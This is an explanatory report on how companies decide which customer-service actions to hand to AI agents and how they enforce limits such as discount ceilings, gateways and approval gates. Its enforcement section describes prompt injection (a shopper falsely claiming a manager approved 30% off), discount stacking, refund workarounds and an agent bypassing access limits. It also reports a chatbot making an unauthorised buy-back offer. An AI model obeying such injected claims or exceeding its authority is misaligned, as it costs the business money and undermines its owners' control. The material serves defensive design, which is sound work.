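# Why companies let AI customer-service agents book and process claims but seldom let them bargain over price

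## What a customer-facing agent can do, and the pattern to be explained

A customer-facing agent is a computer system that talks with a company's customers, by chat or telephone, and can also act in the company's own systems. It can move a flight to another day, open a claim for a damaged suitcase or schedule a test drive. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. Company websites had chatbots before this technology, but most followed a script. The general manager of a Subaru dealership in Texas told WardsAuto that his previous chat service was "very template-driven" and did little more than collect a name and a number for the sales staff.

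Airlines, car dealers and freight companies now let agents do much more than that, but they seem much less willing to let them haggle. A customer can often change a booking or file a claim without an employee, but needs one to negotiate a lower price. That difference is the pattern to be explained. It has to be stated with care, because companies describe what their agents do far more readily than what they don't allow them to do.

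### One booking change, step by step

Suppose a passenger types that she needs to move her Thursday flight to Friday. The airline's software sends the model her message as part of a longer text, which also contains standing instructions, the relevant parts of the airline's policy, the conversation so far and a list of tools. A tool is another piece of software, such as the reservation system, and the list includes a short description of each tool and the details it requires. The model responds with either a reply to the passenger or a tool call, which is a structured request to other software, such as "find booking" with a reference number and a surname.

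The first output is a tool call. The model cannot open the reservation system itself, so ordinary software receives the request, checks that it is complete and that this passenger may see this booking, looks up the booking and returns the result. The result is added to the text, and the model runs again. In this example, the record shows a fare that permits changes for a fee of €40 plus any difference in price. The model makes a second call to search Friday's flights, which returns three. It then writes to the passenger for the first time, listing the three flights and the total cost of each. She picks one and confirms. The model makes a third call, "change booking", with the reference, the new flight and the amount. The reservation system recalculates the fee, takes the payment, reissues the ticket and returns a confirmation, which the model uses to write its last message.

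When an agent rebooks a flight, the model writes a message to the customer and the reservation system changes a record. These are separate events, and nothing in the model guarantees that they agree. The model can write that a flight has moved when no call to the reservation system went through, or offer a discount that no tool can grant. Every call has to pass through software that the company controls, so the company can add checks there.

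Real systems add steps. Capital One, an American bank and large car lender, runs an agent called Chat Concierge on dealers' websites. Capital One's *Driving the future of car buying with agentic AI* describes how the system handles a buyer's request for a test drive. It confirms which car the buyer wants, draws up a plan and checks it for errors and hallucinations (statements with no basis in the facts). It then simulates the plan to check that the outcome follows policy and business rules, and explains the plan to the buyer. Several specialised agents share this work. Sanjiv Yajnik, the bank's president of financial services, told Auto Finance News that the scheduling agent asks the other agents and the customer for the details it lacks.

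Companies choose how much freedom to give the model. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI and runs Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents, described the trade-off at a conference in February 2025, as PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* reported. He said that an agent that converses freely will go in directions nobody planned, and that its owner must accept that "some of the time it may do something that you disagree with". But if a company removes all the freedom, he said, there is no purpose in deploying the technology.

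### Four kinds of action

An agent's possible actions differ in what determines the right outcome. The simplest is giving information. When a passenger asks how many bags her ticket includes, the agent answers from the policy or her record, without changing any record.

A rule-determined action changes something, but its correct outcome follows from records and a written policy, so anyone who has both can check it. The flight change was one example, and a refund on a ticket cancelled within a published 24-hour window is another. Insurance and baggage claims are only partly rule-determined. Claim intake means collecting the details and filing the claim, and a form specifies what is required. The claim decision, whether to pay and how much, sometimes follows from a rule and sometimes takes judgement.

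A discretionary concession is a discount, goodwill payment or better term that policy permits but does not fix. For example, suppose a hotel guest writes that drilling woke her at seven. The hotel's policy lets staff give up to €50 for goodwill, but no rule determines whether she should get nothing, €20 or the full sum. Two good employees could give her different amounts without either making a mistake.

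A company that involves an agent in such decisions can restrict it in several ways. An authority limit, set outside the model, caps what the agent may grant or spend. An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts it. Escalation transfers the conversation to a person. Under abstention, the agent declines to act when its confidence falls below a set threshold. TradeBid, an Irish company that uses AI to assess cars for trade-in, works this way. Its co-founder told The Irish Times that when the software's confidence is too low, "we bring in people to take a look" (*AI agents in car dealerships*, 2026).

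In a negotiation, the agent also faces an opponent. The owner of a used car asks €9,000, the dealer offers €7,500, and each new figure depends on the answer to the last. Both have a reservation price, the worst price they would accept, and both usually hide it. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) gives an example in which both reservation prices are known. A buyer will pay at most $1,000 for a holiday package and the seller will take no less than $910, so any price in between suits both, and they can contest only how to divide the $90. In Cognizant's demonstration, a fixed formula sets the price at the midpoint, $955, and no language model chooses any of the figures. People who haggle have no such formula and have to work out the range from what the other side gives away.

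Quoting a price is a different job from bargaining over it, which starts when the customer answers with a lower figure. C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, receives about 600,000 requests for quotes a year in its North American trucking business. Its staff used to answer 60 to 65% of them, typically in 17 to 20 minutes. The company's finance chief told FreightWaves, in *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?*, that an agent now answers every request in 32 seconds. In October 2026 C.H. Robinson reported that AI had also determined and delivered more than 80,000 quotes for sea and air cargo. So a company can use software to calculate prices on a very large scale.

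### What companies hand over and what they keep

Car sales show the pattern best, because car buyers and dealers have always haggled. Chat Concierge compares vehicles, books test drives and appointments with sales staff, and lets buyers look at financing. It also estimates the value of a buyer's trade-in, as Euromoney's *Prem Natarajan on Capital One's AI stairway to heaven* notes. How much it helps with financing is a little unclear. The sponsor's text in TWIML AI's *How Capital One Delivers Multi-Agent Systems with Rashmi Shetty* says the agent helps buyers get pre-approved for a loan, while Yajnik said it refers customers to a link where they can pre-qualify.

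Chat Concierge can apparently discuss price. Yajnik told WardsAuto that older chat systems could not handle questions about prices, trade-ins or the effect of putting cash down, and that Chat Concierge could draw on machine expertise in all of these areas. But an estimate for a trade-in is not an offer to buy the car, and neither that interview nor Capital One's own description mentions whether the agent may bargain. Kell (2025) writes in *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* that the stated goal was to make it easier to ask questions and "set up appointments with salespeople or schedule a test drive". Presumably the haggling starts once the buyer is in the showroom.

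Similar products for dealers have about the same limits. In April 2026 AutoRaptor (2026), which sells software to independent American dealerships, launched a voice agent that answers common pricing questions from prompts the dealer has configured, can explain rebates and trade-in bonuses, and records the caller's details for the sales staff. The company does not list negotiation among the agent's features. The announcement's headline advertises booked appointments, but the text lists appointment scheduling among the features that "will be available soon". A rival product was already booking appointments in Ireland. Its maker told The Irish Times that it made nine for one dealership in July, five of which ended in a sale.

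Devin Daly, head of Impel, which supplies AI assistants to car dealerships, is the best source for an outright statement that dealers don't let these assistants negotiate. He told car buyers in GOBankingRates' *5 Expert Tips To Get the Best Deal* that "virtually all dealerships put price negotiations in the hands of their salespeople". He said the assistant's role is to pass on to the salesperson that price matters to the customer. Daly is well placed to know, and he has no obvious motive to understate what the assistants do, since he sells them. However, the article is undated consumer advice that cites no count of dealerships, and he gave no reason for the practice.

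One dealership, BMW Toronto, said much the same about itself after its chatbot sent a customer a buy-back price that the dealer then tried to withdraw. The sales manager said that the dealer had never programmed the chatbot to negotiate, only to relay offers that people had made, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. Such cases raise the question of apparent authority, the legal rule that a representative who reasonably seems entitled to speak for a company may bind it.

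The airline examples list more tasks but offer weaker evidence about bargaining. destinationCRM's *Teneo.ai Launches Agentic AI for Airlines* describes what airline agents from Teneo.ai, a seller of customer-service automation, can do. Before the trip, they guide bookings, changes and cancellations, and deal with refund eligibility. On the day, they help with check-in, paid seat changes and rebooking after a disruption. Afterwards, they trace luggage and create claims for bags that arrive late, damaged or not at all. For those claims, the article's table lists intake, required information, policy guidance and status updates, but not deciding what to pay. One entry, "vouchers/credits, fees and exceptions", might cover discretionary concessions, but the article describes the whole process as "policy-aware", which suggests that the agents follow written rules.

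Teneo's table doesn't include bargaining either, but airline staff do not normally haggle with passengers over fares, so we can infer little from its absence about trust in the software. The table also describes a product on sale, not what any airline has switched on. Air India is a better example of actual use, though both accounts of it come from companies describing their own customer. Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* reports that the airline's agent handles about 40,000 queries a day, from booking changes to refund requests. Salesforce (2025) quotes the airline's technology chief on using another system for "certain classes of refund cases".

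Staff at the American insurer Allstate send claimants about 50,000 communications a day, some to request information and some to negotiate settlements. Bain & Company reports that AI now writes almost all of these emails and human representatives review them for accuracy. Software therefore already supplies the wording of some negotiations, but Bain's account does not make clear who or what chooses the sums, which is the more important question here.

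Numeo makes software for trucking firms, which bargain with brokers over the rate for each load. In *The Carrier's Guide to AI Agents in Freight*, Numeo says it keeps this negotiation in email, where a person can review and edit every message before it goes out, and does not hand the relationship to "an autonomous voice on the phone". But Numeo also advertises a voice agent that negotiates rates with brokers by telephone without a human dispatcher, on plans that started at $999 a month in March 2026. The two pages are hard to reconcile unless one describes an older policy. The stated reason may be sincere, but it does not apply to everything Numeo sells.

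Cognizant's article offers a broader reason, that people do not trust agents to make payments or negotiate binding prices on their behalf. But its author was writing mainly about agents that shop for consumers. The remark also groups payments with bargaining, whereas some companies let customer-service software pay refunds but leave bargaining to staff.

Numeo's voice agent is not the only exception. A man in India reported that a voice bot from the used-car company Spinny bargained with him over his father's car and closed the deal. This is one customer's account, which Zee News' *I sold my dad's car to an AI bot* took from LinkedIn.

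No published survey seems to have counted how many companies withhold bargaining from their agents, so "seldom" rests on Daly's remark, a few statements by individual companies and many product descriptions that don't mention negotiation. These descriptions are ambiguous because a company may have forbidden its agent to bargain, never considered it, or set fixed prices for everyone. The pattern looks fairly well supported for car dealerships. In travel and insurance it is more of a reasonable inference from what companies choose to advertise, and in freight, agents that bargain are already on sale.

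## How a company decides which actions to hand over

Companies rarely publish their reasons for giving an AI agent one task and keeping another. But anyone who runs a customer-service department has to weigh much the same factors before letting software act alone: how common the request is, whether it has a correct answer, how bad a mistake would be, whether customers would gain from a mistake, and how much it costs to have a person do the work. Most of these factors can be combined into a single comparison of costs, but the ones that can't matter a good deal for discounts.

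### The five factors

An agent needs connections to the company's systems, a set of test cases and people to maintain both. The company pays for these whether the agent handles ten requests a week or ten thousand, so it makes sense to start with common requests. The company can also learn sooner how often the agent gets these wrong. By a statistical rule of thumb, if the agent handles 300 typical cases without an error, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A large airline could collect 300 booking changes in a morning, but it would need more than 12 years to collect 300 cases of a request that comes up twice a month.

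Someone also has to be able to mark those test cases right or wrong, which is possible for a booking change but not for a goodwill payment like the one to the hotel guest woken by drilling. The hotel could instead compare guests served by the agent with guests served by staff, to see which group costs less in goodwill payments and comes back more often. That might take a year and still wouldn't show which payments were mistakes.

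Even where a right answer exists, it may arrive late. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents for many kinds of work, and found that most agents operate without a quick automatic check. Programming is an exception, because a program either compiles and passes its tests or it doesn't. One team had built an agent that helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment, and it learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delayed approvals. (This is a tool for medical staff and has little in common with a bot that takes in consumers' claims.)

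Both the size of a mistake and the chance of undoing it matter. An employee can still ignore a bad recommendation from software, but, as ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* points out, a wrong action may already have changed a customer's account or committed the company to an expense. Some wrong actions are easy to reverse. If the agent puts the passenger on Saturday's flight and she notices that evening, the airline can move her back, provided Friday's seat is still free. Money the company has paid out is harder to recover. A price may be even harder to take back, because other people react to it. BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on pricing, notes that competitors and customers respond to pricing decisions. It was writing about sales between businesses, but a car dealer has the same problem when one buyer tells a friend how big a discount he got.

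A passenger booked on the wrong flight gains nothing from the mistake, so she complains and the airline learns of it. A customer who gets a discount he wasn't entitled to will probably keep quiet, and he may try the same words again next month. Refund requests often have a correct answer, but the customer can still gain from a wrong one. ITWeb gives the hypothetical example of an agent that refunds a purchase in seconds. Everyone is pleased at first, but the finance department later finds that the refund window had closed and the customer never sent the item back.

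A company also considers the cost of the person whom the agent would replace. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed found the cost of running even the most powerful models negligible compared with that of medical professionals and senior engineers. A customer-service employee usually earns much less, so each automated request saves less and fewer errors wipe out the saving. Companies also can't dispense with all of these employees. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers caught in a chatbot loop to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). If an employee has to be on shift anyway, letting them handle a few discounts as well costs the company little more.

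AI can also save employees time. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that a L'Oréal adviser who wanted to issue a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now types a prompt. The time it takes to handle a case fell by 64%. Shoppers at two of the company's brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, can use the AI tools to track orders and get answers. L'Oréal seems to have automated the steps for issuing a discount but left the decision to the adviser.

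### The comparison in figures

The agent's cost per request is its running cost plus the error rate times the average loss from an error:

agent's cost = running cost + (error rate × average loss)

If the result is lower than the cost of a person, handing over the action saves money. Suppose a person costs $6 per request and running the agent costs $0.50. All figures in this example are invented.

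| Action | Error rate | Average loss per error | Agent's cost per request | Person's cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking change | 1% | $80 | $1.30 | $6 |
| Discount, free hand | 2% | $2,000 | $40.50 | $6 |
| Discount, $100 ceiling | 2% | $100 | $2.50 | $6 |

For the booking change, errors add 1% of $80, or $0.80, to the running cost, and the agent is much cheaper than the person. When the agent can set discounts freely, it makes errors on 2% of requests, only twice as often, but each error costs $2,000, or 25 times as much. The expected loss is $40 per request.

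A $100 ceiling brings the total down to $2.50, even though the model is no better at judging who deserves a discount. That figure is slightly too high because it assumes that every error costs the full $100. It also assumes that the ceiling holds, and ITWeb warns that telling an agent to respect a spending limit is little protection if the payment system lets it spend more.

Rearranging the same calculation gives the highest error rate a company could accept, which is the person's cost minus the running cost, divided by the average loss. For booking changes, this is $5.50 divided by $80, or about 6.9%, so an agent could get one change in 15 wrong and still break even. For discounts without a ceiling, the limit is 0.275%, or one error in about 364 requests. By the rule of thumb above, a company would need roughly 1,100 error-free cases to be confident of meeting that standard, and each case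 would need an agreed correct answer, which discounts generally don't have. With the $100 ceiling, the acceptable rate rises to 5.5%.

Frequency also matters because the company has to recover the cost of building the agent. If connecting it to the booking system costs $200,000 and each change saves $4.70, the company recovers its money after about 43,000 changes. An airline with 500,000 changes a year would do that in about a month. A hotel group with 5,000 would need more than eight years, and would probably have replaced the system by then.

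Reducing the cost of employees' work can also change which actions a company hands over. If a tool like L'Oréal's cut the employee's time by 64%, and her cost fell in proportion, she would cost $2.16 per request. The agent would still be cheaper for booking changes, at $1.30, but not for discounts, where it would cost $2.50 even with the ceiling. Better software for employees can therefore be a reason to leave concessions with them.

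### What the formula leaves out

In the example, only the agent makes mistakes, but real employees also misread fare rules and give money to customers who shout at them. If employees with no limit on discounts also made a $2,000 mistake on 2% of requests, a person would cost $46 per request and the agent $40.50. A sensible company would limit both. Under the same $100 ceiling and with the same error rate, the person would cost $8 and the agent $2.50. The agent's mistakes are therefore a reason to keep discounts for staff only if they are more frequent or more expensive than the mistakes staff make.

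An AI agent's errors could well cost more in total than employees' errors, because one model serves every customer. Different employees make different mistakes, while a fault in the agent can recur in every similar conversation until somebody notices. The average loss per error doesn't show how many errors may happen in the same afternoon.

The error rate may also rise once customers learn of a weakness. If someone finds a story that nearly always gets the full $100 and posts it online, and the error rate rises from 2% to 20%, the agent's cost per request goes from $2.50 to $20.50. People who had never thought of asking for a discount would also start to ask. The ceiling still limits each payment, but 10,000 undeserved payments of $100 come to $1 million. ITWeb makes the same point about small refunds and recommends controls that account for cumulative activity.

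Passengers have little reason to try to raise an agent's error rate on booking changes, though the rate may drift when the airline alters its fares or software. A company can therefore measure the rate in a trial and expect it to stay roughly the same afterwards, which it can't safely assume for discounts. This difference probably matters more than the size of any single loss.

A ceiling on discounts can lose sales, and the formula leaves out that loss. A car dealer's agent that can offer at most $100 off may lose a buyer who would have signed for $300 off a car with a $1,500 margin. The formula counts that conversation as a success because the agent gave no discount.

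Damage to reputation is harder to quantify. Sinch, a Stockholm company that sells communications infrastructure to businesses, asked decision-makers at large companies to name the most significant effect of a technical failure in a conversation between an AI agent and a customer. In Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* (2026), 35% named extra work for human support staff, 34% reputational damage and lost trust, and only 9% a direct loss of revenue. These are opinions about slow replies, lost context and wrong information, so they may not apply to bad discounts. But they suggest that a company that counts only the money lost on the transaction will underestimate its average loss.

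### How teams trade capability for control

Few companies have probably done this exact calculation, but the teams in Pan and colleagues' study generally behave as though errors are expensive. Besides the 20 interviews, the researchers collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all between April and November 2025. Their main survey figures come from the 86 responses about systems in production or on trial. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question, 68% said their agent runs at most ten steps before a person intervenes (one passage of the paper has "fewer than 10"), and 47% said fewer than five.

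The limit of ten steps may be less strict than it sounds. The passenger's booking change took three tool calls, so it would have stayed well within the limit if each call counts as a step. The person who intervenes also doesn't have to be an employee. The caption to the same chart refers to "user intervention", and in a customer chat the user is the customer, who intervenes whenever she replies.

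The sample has other weaknesses. The researchers started with teams in their own professional network and expanded from there. They distributed the survey through events and an online course at Berkeley, an industry meetup and social media. Most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. With 60 answers, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Only 40% of the systems mainly serve outside customers, while 52% serve the company's own employees. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work and advise against treating them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Teams were using Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 at the time, and some may have loosened their limits since newer models came out.

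Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed had fixed the order of the work in advance. The agent for insurance approvals, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't change the order of the tasks. Teams said they restrict autonomy deliberately, for the sake of reliability. The restrictions were especially tight on systems that outsiders use, where the agent might draw only on documents the team had chosen, follow a fixed sequence of actions and stop for approval before any critical step.

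Six teams went further and made their agents read-only, so they can look things up but can't change anything. One of these agents investigates faults in a company's computer systems and proposes a fix, which a human engineer then carries out. An airline's read-only agent could tell a passenger how many bags she may take but couldn't change her flight. The airline would lose much of the benefit of having an agent, but the agent couldn't make a wrong booking.

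Three other teams kept their agents in a sandbox, a copy or simulation of the real system where software can test a change before it takes effect. Another team put its own software between the agent and the live systems. Another gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but reported that the agent could sometimes bypass those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

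Most of these measures serve both quality and security. The teams said they put the quality and correctness of the output ahead of security, which they got largely as a by-product of restricting what the agent could do. That may be good enough for a tool that only colleagues use, but it is less reassuring for a public chat, where some users will try to get something out of the system, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieve confidential or sensitive data.

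### Why companies with mature guardrails report more rollbacks

Leaks of personal data were also the most common cause of trouble in Sinch's survey on customer communications. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the company surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in January 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in ten countries and six industries. An independent panel firm recruited them. Sinch paid for the research and says it did not direct the findings, but it has an obvious interest in the conclusion that companies need better communications infrastructure.

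According to Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 62% of the organisations had an agent live with customers. Of those, 74% had at some point rolled back or shut down an agent because of what Sinch calls a governance failure. Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) puts exposure of personal data first among the causes, at 31%, followed by hallucination or risk to the brand at 22% and the lack of a usable audit trail at 16%. (The percentages in its chart differ slightly.)

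The 74% is the share of surveyed companies that had "ever" rolled back an agent, so it can't go into the cost formula as an error rate. Sinch's question counts a company that withdrew one agent for an afternoon the same as one that gave up on the technology, and it also counts a company that had one leak and a million good conversations. The published causes don't include wrong refunds or unauthorised discounts, although either could come under risk to the brand. The survey is more useful as a warning about agents that only give information, which are supposedly safe. Such an agent can't spend money but can still show one customer another's address, so its average loss may be large.

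Among organisations that described their guardrails (safety controls) as fully mature, the share with a rollback was higher still, at 81%. Sinch thinks the most likely explanation is that these organisations have better monitoring and so notice failures that others miss. A result in Sinch's *The visibility gap that's dividing leaders* (2026) fits this explanation but doesn't show that guardrails uncover more faults. In that report, 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, against 69% of business leaders. Sinch says the two groups work at the same organisations, though its description of the method doesn't mention pairing respondents by employer. If Sinch is right, some managers don't know about rollbacks at their own organisations, and the reported rate depends on who is asked.

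Exposure could produce the same result. A company that has used more agents, in more channels, for longer has had more chances to withdraw one, and the question covers its whole history. Sinch found that in financial services each step up in guardrail maturity made an organisation twice as likely to be at the most advanced level of deployment. That sector's rollback rate of only 69% doesn't rule out exposure as an explanation, because it combines banks with mature guardrails and banks without them.

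The regional figures don't settle it either. According to Sinch, Asia-Pacific leads in both deployment and rollbacks, with 83% of organisations there reporting a rollback, as we would expect if greater exposure led to more rollbacks. But Sinch's regional briefs show that North America had a larger share of organisations with an agent in production than Europe, the Middle East and Africa (64% against 55%), and a smaller share reporting a rollback (63% against 70%). The deployment figures also count any company with at least one live agent, whereas exposure depends on how many agents a company runs and for how long.

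The causation may also be reversed. A company that has had to switch off an agent in public has good reason to build stronger guardrails, and a year later its managers may describe them as mature. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn’t enough* (2026) reports that 38% of engineering teams with agents in production spend most of their time on guardrails, compared with 29% of teams that haven't launched yet. This difference fits this explanation and the exposure explanation equally well.

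Respondents rated the maturity of their own guardrails, and their ratings differed. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called them fully mature, but only 18% of directors and managers did, Sinch reports. A rollback can also be a sign of caution as well as failure, since a careful company might withdraw an agent over a fault that a careless one would ignore.

Sinch doesn't apply its own explanation consistently. Its regional brief for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, also titled *The AI Production Paradox*, suggests that strict privacy rules "prevent incidents, not just delay them", because data leaks there are five points below the global average. By Sinch's reasoning elsewhere, the low figure might only mean that companies failed to notice leaks. Its case for better infrastructure has a similar problem. Sinch's *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (2026) reports that the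 strongest correlation in the survey, 0.52, is between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. But Sinch also found that confident organisations had no fewer rollbacks than the rest.

Better monitoring may explain part of the gap between 74% and 81%, but greater exposure and guardrails built after a failure look at least as likely. To distinguish these explanations, Sinch would need to count rollbacks per agent and per month, and record whether the guardrails were built before or after the failure.

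## How limits on an agent are enforced

A ceiling on discounts protects a company only if the agent can't go over it. Companies can enforce such limits in several layers, from a sentence in the model's instructions to software that the model cannot change. Suppose a shopper looking at a €400 coat on a clothing shop's website writes, "I've bought from you for years. Give me 30% off and I'll order now." The shop lets its agent give regular customers up to 10% off, and a supervisor must approve anything more. The shopper is asking for €120 off, but the agent can offer at most €40 without approval.

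### Instructions, tools and checks on each call

The easiest layer of enforcement to add is a sentence in the agent's standing instructions, or prompt, such as "Never offer more than 10% off." This probably settles most requests for a discount, because most shoppers ask once and accept the answer. But the model receives both the instruction and the shopper's message as text, so if she writes that the manager has approved 30% for loyal customers this week, the model may offer her that discount. Security specialists call a deliberate attempt of this kind prompt injection.

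Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells software for limiting what agents can do. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that language models don't reliably separate commands from data, and advises companies to treat the model as untrusted. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice, but *PolicyGuard* (2026), a research paper on customer-service agents, also concludes that instructions alone are not enough to enforce limits.

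Another vendor, Salesforce, reports in *Still Running Agentic Pilots?* that its customer Datasite, which runs a platform for company mergers, replaced its most sensitive instructions with code that runs the same way every time. The reported rate of failed conversations fell from roughly 33% to about 0.5%. These figures are weak evidence of how often a model ignores a written instruction, because Salesforce doesn't define a failed conversation and Datasite also made customers ask a proper question before the agent would transfer them to a person.

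The shop can go further and leave "apply discount" off the agent's list of tools. AWS's gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the company's systems, can automatically hide any tool that the company's rules never allow the agent to use. Nothing the shopper writes can then lower the coat's price, unless another tool has the same effect. For example, an agent that can issue refunds could charge the shopper €400 and then refund €120.

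Without the discount tool, the agent also can't offer the 10% discounts the shop was happy to give. The shop can instead keep the tool and have ordinary code in a gateway check each call. AWS gives the example of a bulk discount open only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, excluding limited editions and seasonal products. The gateway refuses every call that no rule permits. The customer's tier comes from her login, which the model can't alter, but the number of items comes from the model's own tool call. If the model enters 50 when the basket holds five, the call passes. The obvious fix is to have the discount tool count the items in the basket itself.

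In the coat example, the code would refuse a call for a 30% discount however persuasive the shopper was. Such checks are also fast. Amazon claimed in December 2025 that its checks took milliseconds, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured a median delay of 0.72 milliseconds for a similar system with 32 agents running at once.

Some rules depend on what was said in the conversation, which a check on a single call doesn't cover. The shop might require the agent to offer free delivery before any discount, or to get the shopper's explicit agreement before placing the order. *PolicyGuard* adds a second language model that reads the whole conversation and blocks a call if a required step is missing. This catches more violations, but the second model can make mistakes, so the shop loses the certainty of a check written in code.

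In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) turn the written policy into a map of steps and have a model check the agent's progress at each customer turn. They tested this on simulated service tasks for airlines, shops and telecoms companies. The share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, but it still failed at least once on the other 38%.

Someone also has to turn the policy into code. *NOMOS* (2026) lists several methods in which a language model writes the first draft and people, tests or a mathematical prover check it. Mistakes are easy to make. AWS shows an amendment to its bulk-discount rule that looks stricter because it adds a condition, but it allows an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old rule would have blocked.

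AWS's newest product, Greenlight, looks for mistakes in the rules that limit AI agents. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the product flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Greenlight is still in preview. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow airline policies.

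AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that mathematical logic leaves no way for an agent to break "a specified rule", according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. However, Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (2026) reports AWS's caveat that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the company has described. If somebody at the clothing shop types 40 instead of 10 as the maximum discount, the software will enforce 40.

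Garman also warned that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step has about a 35% chance of success over 1,000 steps (the figure is closer to 37%). That calculation applies to long autonomous jobs. The flight change described earlier took three tool calls, and at the same error rate 99.7% of such changes would succeed. For customer service, the number of customers matters more than the number of steps. Computertrends quotes a more relevant example from AWS, in which an airline making 100,000 booking changes a day could strand 1,000 passengers with an error rate of 1%.

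### Ceilings and approvals

An authority limit is the simplest of these checks because it only compares two numbers. In AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, developers create a refund tool, add a rule that permits amounts under $1,000, and send two test requests. The gateway allows the $500 request and refuses the $2,000 one. AWS made Policy generally available in March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

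Even a limit this simple can be written incorrectly. *Understanding Cedar policies*, in AWS's own manual, gives the requirement as a maximum refund of "$500 or less", but the very short rule printed beneath it permits only amounts below $500. The gateway would therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500, a harmless error.

A more serious gap is that an agent can grant a discount repeatedly. According to AWS's documentation, each rule checks a call only for who is asking, which tool is being called and the details of the request. A limit on each call therefore doesn't by itself account for earlier calls. If the shopper keeps pressing and the agent applies 10% three times, the price of the coat falls from €400 to €360, then €324, then €291.60. She gets 27% off, though no call breaks the limit. The shop could prevent this by having the discount tool refuse a second discount on the same order.

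An approval gate would send the request for 30% to a supervisor. In VentureBeat's *AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*, AWS's David Richardson described a similar arrangement for refunds, in which an agent could grant up to $100 alone but would need a further step for anything higher. A gate stops whatever an attentive supervisor would refuse. But AWS warns of approval fatigue, and ITWeb notes that a reviewer who can't see the evidence may approve requests routinely. The gate also keeps the shopper waiting after she has offered to order at once.

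### Acting only when confident

The layers so far apply fixed rules, whereas abstention depends on an estimate of how likely each action is to be right. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the technology company T-Tech built a system that uses abstention for support staff who handle credit requests, account checks and changes to customers' data.

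T-Tech first recorded its operators at work, typically for a week or at least one business cycle, capturing what was on the operator's screen, the last 30 chat messages and what the operator did next. The company then trained a fairly small language model to predict that next action. On past cases, the trained model chose the right type of action 79% of the time, compared with 48% for the best general-purpose model given only a prompt. The trained model had a slight advantage because it had seen how these particular operators work, but the method is meant to learn from them so that nobody has to write the procedures down.

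In the second stage, the model suggested actions to operators. It could move between screens by itself, but an operator had to accept or correct any critical action, such as sending a message or closing the chat. Operators accepted 51% of its messages, compared with 87% of its clicks on buttons and other controls, 85% of its proposals to close a chat and 92% of its transfers to a colleague.

Rejected messages were not necessarily wrong. Borovkov and colleagues examined 9,370 rejected suggestions of all kinds from four days and estimated that about 43% were real errors by the model and 37% had been acceptable. In the acceptable cases, the operator had, for example, wanted a softer phrase or made an optional extra check.

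The third stage let the system act alone. T-Tech used the operators' decisions to train a second model, the critic, which scores each critical action from 0 to 1 by how likely an operator would be to accept it. The system carries out the action if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise hands the case to an operator. T-Tech sets the threshold so that operators would accept more than a target share of the actions that reach it. Borovkov and colleagues give 90% as an example target but don't report the threshold itself.

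In a test on past cases, the critic's precision was only about 75%, below the 90% target. Presumably T-Tech has to set a strict threshold to reach that target, and so hand over more cases. At first an operator also reviewed the end of every session, but T-Tech dropped that review once the results were good enough.

The system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. T-Tech measured the time saved in three experiments that assigned customers to groups at random:

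| What T-Tech compared | Customers per group | Length of test | Operator time per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone, then selective automation | 15,500 | 7 days | 227 s → 139 s (−39%) |
| Older scripted chatbot, then selective automation | 77,000 | 32 days | 125 s → 105 s (−16%) |
| Selective automation with an operator's final check, then without it | 17,000 | 7 days | 188 s → 150 s (−20%) |

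For the last experiment the paper reports a 25% reduction, but its own times give 20%. (Dividing the saving by the shorter time gives 25%, which may be how the error arose.)

Evaluators who scored samples of the chats found no statistically significant loss of quality in any of the tests, though they could have missed a small one. The definition of an automated session is also rather generous. A session counts if the customer stops replying, and a later message from the same customer starts a new one, so some of the 45% may be people who gave up.

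The paper's description of its method allows the system to send any message that the critic approves, but its ethical statement requires explicit human approval to send a message. The first account seems closer to what happened, since 45% of sessions ran without an operator.

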